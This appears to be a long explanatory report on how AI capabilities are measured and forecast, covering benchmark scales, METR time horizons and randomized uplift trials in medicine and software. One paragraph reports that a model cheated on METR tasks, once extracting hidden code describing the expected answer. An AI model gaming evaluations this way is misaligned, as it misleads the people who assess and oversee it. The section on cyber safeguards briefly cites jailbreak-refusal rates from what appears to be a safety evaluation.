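*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always represents the same increase, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. A model with a higher score is usually better at the kind of task tested, but the size of the gap depends on which tasks the benchmark's makers included.

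Suppose developers release three models a year apart. The first can do only easy tasks, the second can also do medium ones, and the third can also do hard ones. Two benchmarks each have 100 tasks, including 20 easy ones and 20 that none of the models can do. The benchmarks differ only in the other 60 tasks.

| Model | Benchmark with 10 medium and 50 hard tasks | Benchmark with 50 medium and 10 hard tasks |
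|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 20% |
| Second | 30% | 70% |
| Third | 80% | 80% |

Progress seems to speed up on one benchmark and slow down on the other, although the models are the same and both benchmarks rank them in the same order.

The scoring rule can have a similar effect. If a model's chance of meeting each criterion rises from 80% to 90% and then to 95%, its score under partial credit rises by 10 points and then by 5. If each task has ten independent criteria and only complete answers count, the score rises from 11% to 35% and then to 60%, with no sign of a slowdown.

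Real measurements of acceleration also depend on the tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, though there was too little early data to rule one out. Programs can check answers in programming and mathematics, so both fields suit reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Epoch AI therefore cautions that AI progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose results are harder to check.

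### One scale from many benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale to reduce dependence on any one set of tasks. This is possible because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which one common factor explained about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores.

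The index gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D. It also gives each benchmark a slope, a, for how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

The method chooses the values that best fit all the known results together. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 would score 50%, one at 160 would score 73%, and one at 170 would score 88%. The second gain in score is smaller, but both are ten points of progress on the index. The method can also compare two models tested on different benchmarks, as long as results from other models connect those benchmarks.

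But the index doesn't have a natural unit either. Its points are equal only if scores follow this curve, and if many of the benchmarks test code and mathematics, progress in those fields will raise the index most. The index also didn't reflect the 17-point gap between its two top models on Epoch AI's own work.

Comparing the pace of progress across periods requires a scale on which each point represents the same amount of progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a November report on Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It also estimated that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. The estimate of the speedup relies on the Epoch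 Capabilities Index. The acceleration is smaller than it looks if a point on the index represents less real progress at today's level than it did in 2024, and larger if it represents more.

A common scale can still help predict scores. Pimpale and colleagues tested several forecasting methods on past data from 38 models. Predicting the best benchmark scores directly from release dates gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Predicting the common factor first and then converting it into scores reduced the error to 8.2 points. Some of these tests covered only two months, so they are weak evidence about forecasts several years ahead.

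### METR's time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed a scale with a more familiar unit, human working time. Agents at the time seemed to have more trouble with stringing many actions together than with any single step, so longer tasks ought to be harder for them. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert takes to do tasks that the model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing.

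To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and k is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

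GPT-5 makes a good example because two points on its curve are known. A forum post, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), lists its 50% horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. These figures imply that k is about 0.81. The formula then gives GPT-5 a 66% chance on a one-hour task and a 26% chance on an eight-hour task. For a 99% chance, the task would have to take a person only about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Still, the calculation suggests that a model with a two-hour horizon is far from doing two-hour tasks reliably.

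The 50% is an average over tasks of that length, and a model's success rate can vary widely from one task to another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Users who learn which tasks the model does reliably could get much more from it than the average suggests.

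Agents usually finish tasks much faster than people, so the horizon also isn't the time an agent can work unattended. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so an agent can't necessarily take over other jobs of the same length. METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or contractor, because someone who already knew the project would finish sooner. It also expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

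Tasks that take people longer are not necessarily harder for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analyzed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, METR's assumption was close to correct, which is reassuring about estimates for recent models, whose horizons are all well above 30 minutes.

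### How a forecast depends on the doubling time

METR found that the time horizon had grown exponentially, so forecasters usually describe the trend by its doubling time. The time needed to reach a target is

months = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

A time horizon of 2 hours has to double about 6.4 times to reach a working month of 167 hours. This would take about 26 months if the horizon doubles every 4 months, and about 45 months if it doubles every 7. A forecaster who started in August 2025, when GPT-5's horizon was a little over 2 hours, would expect the horizon to reach a working month in the autumn of 2027 or the spring of 2029, respectively.

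Past data support both rates, depending on the period. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days (7 months) historically, 185 days (6 months) in 2024 and 135 days (4.5 months) in 2025. A forecaster has to decide whether the recent rate is a lasting change or a temporary spurt, and can't tell from the curve alone.

Errors in the human times affect the forecast less than one might expect. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for the uncertainty of averages based on only a few people. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. With a 4-month doubling time, a factor of 2.3 moves the forecast date by about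 5 months. The doubling time could change if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best professionals, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

The choice of tasks affects the trend more. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on an expanded set of tasks. The new horizons were generally within the earlier margins of error, but the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from about 165 days to about 131. Over the 6.4 doublings needed to reach a horizon of one working month, that change would bring the projected date forward by about seven months.

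A forecast based carefully on the trend can still be too low. In mid-January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about 5 hours, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the prediction already looked much too conservative. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

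### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

METR published a major update on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that these capabilities are both improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by the technology news site The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach a working month in about seven more months.

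One difficulty is a shortage of long tasks. METR had warned in May that its old suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Cotra explains that the suite had far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that METR more often had to guess how long the very long ones would take a person. When a model succeeds on nearly every task, the curve has to extend beyond the tasks that could test it.

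Cheating also makes horizons harder to compare over time, because a change in the horizon could reflect a change in cheating or in the testers' ability to catch it. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating attempts.

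There is also work that no program can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR has added much longer tasks, more open-ended ones and some that require judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

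Models have improved on the judgement tasks. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But nobody can calculate a doubling time from verbal grades, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. METR can therefore measure growth most precisely on tasks with checkable answers, which also suit reinforcement learning. Applying the 3.6-month doubling time to research as a whole would assume that judgement improves at the same rate.

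### When longer tasks are not harder

The time horizon only makes sense if AI succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer. RLI offers a test of this outside software, because its freelancers reported their hours. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by those hours, the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer.

In the logistic formula, a flat line means k is close to zero. Task length then makes almost no difference to the chance of success, so no particular length marks the limit of what the model can do. The Center concluded that the time-horizon model fits RLI poorly and kept the automation rate as its main measure.

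The type of work seems to matter more than its length. Current models can't transcribe music, which can be quick for a skilled professional, but they can finish some digital art and coding tasks in minutes that would take a person hours. Longer projects might still be harder for AI within a single type of work, such as animation. RLI's overall results might not show this if its longer projects happen to be of types that suit AI.

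The result also rests on few successes. The best model completed about 38 of the 240 projects and GPT-5.5 only 15, so each group of projects of similar length contains a handful of successes at most. These are enough to cast doubt on a steep decline like the one in software, but the analysis could easily miss a gentle one. It will become more informative as models complete more projects.

### Crashing waves and rising tides

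A trend in average scores can also mislead, because very different changes can produce it. The average might rise steadily because AI is slowly improving at everything, or because it suddenly masters one group of tasks after another. The MIT study *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) calls the first pattern a rising tide and the second a crashing wave. Workers would have little warning of a crashing wave, since AI would fail at their tasks until shortly before it could do most of them.

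The researchers derived more than 6,000 tasks from O*NET, choosing text-based work that a language model could plausibly do. Experienced workers evaluated the models' output more than 60,000 times. The results looked much more like a rising tide. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

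Mertens and colleagues project that, if recent trends continue, leading models will succeed at 88% to 97% of most text-based tasks by 2030. A projection this long depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. The success rate rose from 60% to 70% in five quarters, and a straight line through those points would pass 100% in 2029. A rough alternative is to assume that the odds of success grow by the same factor in each period. The odds rose from 1.5:1 to about 2.3:1 over the same five quarters, and continuing at that pace gives a success rate of 92% to 94% during 2030, which is inside the published range.

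The projection's standard, "minimally sufficient quality", is lower than the professional standards of RLI and GDPval. A model could reach 95% on the MIT tasks while people still redo much of its output. The tasks also exclude work that a language model couldn't attempt, so the projection doesn't cover whole occupations.

Mertens and colleagues' finding is still useful because it draws on a far wider range of office work than METR's suite and suggests that early, partial success on a type of task is a warning of later success. But its data end in 2025, before the large gains on RLI and APEX-Agents. Gradual progress towards a minimal standard may also produce sudden changes in use if many employers are waiting for the same level of reliability.

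### Checking a forecast from February 2025

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on three agent benchmarks for the start of 2026. They first extended a straight line through the leading models' Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. They then used an S-shaped curve to convert those ratings into benchmark scores.

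"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix real software problems. At the time, Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored about 33% with the paper's simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. The paper forecast that by January 2026, scores would reach 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% for the best systems.

The forecast for the best systems was close but too high. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and other leading results were also around 80%. The top score had risen by about 19 points instead of the predicted 25. This 6-point error is smaller than the method's typical error of 9.5 points on past data, and much smaller than the roughly 19-point error from assuming that scores would not change.

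The 54% forecast for simple scaffolds was probably much too low. Models had reached about 75% by August 2025, and Epoch AI found that the choice of scaffold changed GPT-5's score by at most 11%, so a model with a simple scaffold would have scored well above 54%. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too low, because their method didn't account for new models that reason at length before answering. These models could do some of the work that elaborate scaffolds used to do.

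Other forecasts made at about the same time overestimated progress, whereas Cotra had underestimated it. AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress published in April 2025, implied a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August. A commenter in tdo's forum thread pointed out that the best actual score was 10 points lower.

Pimpale and colleagues' central estimate was that agents would match human experts on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval this wide is reasonable given how few leading models they had to learn from, but it makes the forecast hard to prove wrong and gives governments little idea of when to be ready.

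### From predicted scores to real work

Forecasts of benchmark scores have often been useful a year ahead, but performance on real work can follow a different trend. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data on AI's performance on work inside OpenAI and Google. Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style horizons at 80% success. For comparable models, these horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. For the leading model in September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

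The comparison doesn't refute METR's measurements, because it uses extrapolated horizons and different tasks. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to their length, so an agent could be as capable as METR found and still look far worse in the companies' data. Suppose 15% of real requests are impossible because a file or permission is missing. If GPT-5 performed on the rest as METR's curve predicts, its 80% horizon would fall from 25 minutes to less than 5, while its 50% horizon would fall only from 137 minutes to about 88.

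Those failures matter for a forecast about jobs, though, because a person still has to find the missing file or ask for permission, however capable the agent is. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted, and a constant share of impossible tasks would explain that less easily. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check, and people disagree about how to interpret the gap.

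METR acknowledged in 2025 that it was unclear how its rapidly rising measure corresponded to real-world effects. The forecasts that later proved roughly right were of test scores, and a forecaster could predict 87% on SWE-bench Verified without taking a view on how much faster programmers would work or how many of them firms would hire. Forecasters could earn more trust on these effects by also publishing dated predictions of them, along with the benchmark trend they relied on, so that others could check both.

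## What people achieve when they use the model

Forecasts of benchmark scores concern what an agent can do alone. Much of AI's effect on society will depend on people who ask a model for help and then decide what to do with the answer. Uplift is the difference that access to AI makes to what people achieve, measured against people without it:

uplift = average result with access − average result without access

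Researchers use the term for faster programming, better diagnoses, and the help a model might give a novice in a biology laboratory.

The second average is harder to get. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) found that social scientists who had started using coding agents on their own produced more research than those who hadn't. The agents may have made them more productive, or productive researchers may have been quicker to try agents. A randomized trial avoids this problem by assigning access at random. With enough participants, the two groups will be about equally skilled and ambitious, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the access.

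Trials normally count everyone given access to the tool, including people who never open it. They therefore measure the effect of offering AI, which a hospital needs to know before it buys a licence. This effect can be much smaller than the effect on someone who uses the tool all day. Some trials add a third group. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) describes a trial in which some patients about to see a specialist used a chatbot alone, some used it with help from staff, and some went without it. Comparing the first two groups shows how much the chatbot's usefulness depends on that help.

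### The model, the doctor and the patient

A benchmark measures how the model performs alone. A trial can also measure how people perform with and without the model and, in medicine, what happens to the patients.

A model's score when it works alone can be very different from the score people get when they use it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Some had the usual reference material, and the others had GPT-4 as well. Experts who didn't know which group a doctor belonged to graded the reasoning. The median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. The trial was small, and its margin of error leaves room for a benefit of up to 8 points or a loss of up to 4. Because the doctors worked on written cases rather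 than treating patients, the trial couldn't measure effects on patients' health.

An invented example shows why the score for doctor and model together can fall almost anywhere. A doctor is right in 70% of cases and a model in 90%, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 63% of cases, only the model is right in 27%, and only the doctor is right in 7%. If the doctor never abandons an answer that the model agrees with, their accuracy together is

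63% + a × 27% + (1 − b) × 7%

where a is the share of the model's good corrections that the doctor accepts, and b is the share of its bad ones.

| What the doctor does | Accuracy together |
|---|---|
| Accepts only the bad corrections | 63% |
| Ignores the model | 70% |
| Accepts a fifth of all corrections, good or bad | 74% |
| Accepts every correction | 90% |
| Accepts only the good corrections | 97% |

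A benchmark might show that a model is right 90% of the time, but it doesn't measure how often a doctor using the model will follow its correct advice or catch its errors. The doctor can lower the accuracy of the final decisions by ignoring good advice, or raise it above what either could achieve alone by catching the model's errors.

### Why good advice goes unused

Goh and colleagues suggested that doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but they didn't test these explanations. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* later examined one possibility, that doctors tell the chatbot too little. It sorted doctors' chat logs from two trials by how much of each case the doctor had entered. Some doctors pasted in the whole case, some entered parts of it or a summary, and others typed short queries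 as if using a search engine. None of these approaches was associated with higher scores. This makes it less likely that the model's advantage disappears simply because doctors leave out information, and suggests studying what they do with the reply.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that the format of the model's advice had a large effect on doctors' accuracy in an experiment on radiology cases. Doctors who saw the model's standard output were 5.0 percentage points more accurate than doctors without advice, and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate, but neither gain was statistically significant.

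The type of decision may also matter. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* compares Goh and colleagues' trial with another, in which 92 doctors decided how to manage five patients described in writing. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points, plus or minus about 4, and added about two minutes per case. GPT-4 clearly helped in this trial but not in Goh and colleagues', although both used written cases and graded answers with a rubric.

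People with less expertise tend to gain more from AI support. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, AI support raised the share of correct treatment decisions from 67% to 83% among junior specialists and from 60% to 85% among non-specialists. The estimated gain for experts was not statistically significant, partly because they already made few mistakes.

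But inexperienced users may also find it harder to notice bad advice, which even licensed doctors sometimes miss. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) had 46 doctors answer dermatology questions with a model's help, without telling them in advance that some of its answers or citations were wrong. The doctors became more accurate overall because the model was right far more often than it was wrong, but they also relied on it when they shouldn't have. In the invented example, both a and b would be above zero.

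Exam scores poorly predict how much a model helps the people who use it. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* notes that advanced models match or exceed trained doctors on kidney specialists' certification exams, but that evidence that access to a model improves doctors' diagnoses in realistic settings is limited and mixed. More realistic benchmarks only partly solve this problem. OpenAI's HealthBench grades a model's written replies in health conversations, which is closer to real use than a multiple-choice exam, but it doesn't measure whether the person understands, believes and acts on the reply, or whether the patient gets better.

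### A tool that checks every visit

A tool can avoid some of these problems by giving feedback without being asked. Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a year's internship see most of the patients. In early 2024 it gave them an AI assistant based on a language model. Officers had to click a button during the visit and choose what they wanted feedback on, and they used the assistant in only about 60% of visits.

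*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the redesigned version, AI Consult. It runs in the background and checks the patient's record whenever the officer finishes an important part, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the officer can ignore. The officer must acknowledge a red alert before the visit continues, but still makes every decision.

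Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda also had to make red alerts rarer, because officers start ignoring a system that alerts them too often. It chose GPT-4o over slower reasoning models because even good advice is useless if it arrives late.

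Penda randomly assigned AI Consult to about half its officers from January to April 2025. The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 doctors reviewed the records of 5,666 of them without knowing which officers had the tool. In the main period, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Pairs of reviewers agreed only moderately about what counted as an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

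For anyone forecasting from model scores, the most useful finding is that AI Consult's effect changed considerably while the underlying model, GPT-4o, stayed the same. GPT-4o's benchmark scores could not have predicted that change. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could easily have been chance. Officers who could see the tool's red alerts left them unresolved almost as often as officers who couldn't. Penda then sped up the software, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to coach the others, and told officers how their record compared with their peers'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the group without it.

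Visits also took longer with AI Consult, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. A clinic with a queue has to weigh the reduction in errors against seeing fewer patients each day.

### From better notes to healthier patients

When Penda phoned patients about a week later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 38% of patients answered. Patients' reports also may not be a good measure of care. Patients given medicine that reviewers judged inappropriate were less likely to look for care elsewhere than those given only appropriate medicine (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got what they wanted.

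A second study, designed mainly to measure patient benefit, followed immediately. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomized trial of AI Consult with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

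Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%, but the margin of error was from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The adjustment reversed the direction of the raw difference because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. For example, one clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the control group. An NPR story republished by Michigan Public, *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), mentions the 23% decrease and correctly adds that it wasn't statistically significant. A reader who remembers only the 23% will be much more optimistic about the tool than the trial justifies.

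Treatment failure was so rare that the trial could only have detected a large effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.8%, a trial would need roughly 73,000 patients in each group, even if every patient saw a different officer. One of the trial's researchers told NPR that it would take about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Diagnostic errors are much more common. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that these errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, which a trial could detect with about 1,100 reviewed visits per group. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes the general dilemma that researchers can more easily attribute a change to the tool when they measure something close to it, such as a diagnosis, but outcomes such as deaths matter more.

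In the intermediate results, expert reviewers were more likely to judge that officers with AI Consult had recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But the reviewers were judging the officers' notes, which the tool prompts officers to write more fully, so the notes may have improved more than the care. Prescriptions depend less on how fully officers write their notes. Among patients with a fever, 76% in the AI group and 79% in the control group received antibiotics, and the researchers found no evidence that the tool made antibiotic use more appropriate.

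A newer model might not make much difference. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the experts considered the officers' response unjustified in 72%. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives for officers to act on the alerts. The review didn't measure the problems that GPT-4o missed, and a better model could find some of them. But when advice is already this good, getting people to follow it would probably bring the larger gain.

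A person and a model working together at the clinics also achieved something that neither could have done alone. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. AI Consult flagged his high heart rate and recommended checking his heart. Njeri listened with a stethoscope, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says she would otherwise have missed it, and the model had no way to listen to his chest.

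### What METR found in early 2025

Programming seemed more likely to show immediate gains, since models already did well on coding benchmarks and programmers were eager to use them. In one early experiment, developers with an AI assistant finished a simple web server 56% faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested for the same effect in ordinary work. That trial, conducted for METR, covered the tools of February to June 2025, so its result is now historical.

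The 16 developers had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects were mature, averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards for changes. Each developer listed real tasks of up to about two hours, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A virtual coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, although they could choose other tools or none. METR paid them $150 an hour.

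Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer on those where AI was allowed, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts' predictions were even further off, with economists expecting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for replies and check the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well. An expert who already knows which line to change gains little from a tool that has to search for it, and the tool had no access to the projects' unwritten rules.

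A software project's rules for contributions also help explain why benchmark scores were misleading. Becker and colleagues found preliminary evidence that an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often get the core of a task right on its own, but without the documentation, tests or style the project required. An automated benchmark might pass that work, but the project's maintainers would send it back.

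### Why the experiment was hard to repeat

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more, and the new recruits took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include zero, but METR believes that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026 and that its estimates of the speedup are too low.

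The later trial ran into a problem because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and the lower pay of $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. The forum post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, by a participant in the first trial, describes similar behavior, so the 2025 result may also have been affected, though probably less.

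If developers leave out even a modest share of their tasks, a trial can miss most of the benefit of AI. Suppose ten tasks would each take equally long without AI, and AI reduces the time for three of them by 80% and for the other seven by 5%. The true saving is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 5%, or 27.5%. If developers submit only the seven, the trial will measure a saving of 5%, however carefully METR randomizes the tasks it receives.

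Developers also abandoned some tasks that they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one developer finished none of these. Others ran several agents at once or switched to unrelated work while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long a single task had taken. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI. The last option would stop people from holding back individual tasks, but would make recruiting the developers who depend most on AI even harder.

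### Faster work and more valuable work

Time saved is harder to define when people choose different tasks because they have AI. METR (2026) therefore distinguishes uplift on the tasks people would have done anyway, uplift on the tasks they now choose, and uplift in the value of their work. Suppose a researcher spends one hour using AI to build an interactive chart that would have taken ten hours by hand. AI made the researcher ten times as fast on that task, but it didn't save nine hours if the researcher would never have spent ten hours on the chart. The benefit is then the value of the chart minus the value of the hour spent on it.

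METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR has reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Developers in its first trial had overestimated the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points, and METR's own staff, who know that result, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so.

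Using work records avoids relying on people's memories, but it requires other assumptions. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using Claude Code and estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, but they cover only tasks for which people had chosen to use Claude Code. Epoch AI applied a similar method to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It estimated that on a small but growing share of the days they worked on Codex, engineers produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI.

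Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic achieves, though some colleagues at METR disagree. The estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 47% more code per hour of expected work when they could use AI, but they took longer to finish than when they couldn't.

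Time spent on a task also doesn't measure problems that appear later. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), computing students with coding agents were more productive at first, but they understood their code less well and found it harder to extend. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that only part of the gain from agents reached firms' finished software because code review was slower.

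Anthropic's trial with social scientists, published in December 2026, measured how access to a coding agent affected research output. It began in March with researchers who hadn't yet adopted coding agents. Anthropic gave 400 of them two months of free access to Claude Code and surveyed them and a control group over six months. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects, but they didn't submit or post more papers. The apparent effect on productivity therefore depends on whether one counts projects or papers.

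Six months is a short time to finish a social science paper, so some of the extra projects may still become papers. The control group could also use AI, and 35% of them used it for data analysis, compared with 42% of the researchers given free access. The gaps were 9 points for data cleaning and 11 for checking results. If free access leads one more researcher in ten to use an agent, and the agent raises that person's output by half, the group's average output rises by only 5%. The trial is good evidence that handing out Claude Code didn't quickly produce many more papers, but much weaker evidence about what the agent does for a researcher who uses it every day. As AI use spreads, fewer people will be left to serve as a comparison.

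## Forecasting misuse in biology and cybersecurity

Developers and governments have to judge the dangers of misuse in biology and cybersecurity in advance, so they rely more on test scores here than they do for office work. A hospital can cancel its licence for a disappointing chatbot, but if someone used a model to start an epidemic, the evidence would come too late to be of use.

Developers use test results to decide on safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a broad goal. While testing Astra, a model it had not yet released, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out this level, and it stepped up its security controls and the testing of its safeguards. According to SecurityWeek, the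 classification requires additional safeguards before release. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set stricter limits for accounts it considered higher-risk.

Showing that an attack can't be ruled out takes much less evidence than showing that it will probably happen. Suppose some precautions cost $10 million and would prevent an attack that does $10 billion of damage. They are worth paying for if the chance of the attack is above 1 in 1,000. A test result can therefore justify a safeguard even when it is weak evidence that an attack will happen. The more serious mistake is false reassurance, for example when poor elicitation makes a dangerous model look safe.

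### Expert answers to virology questions

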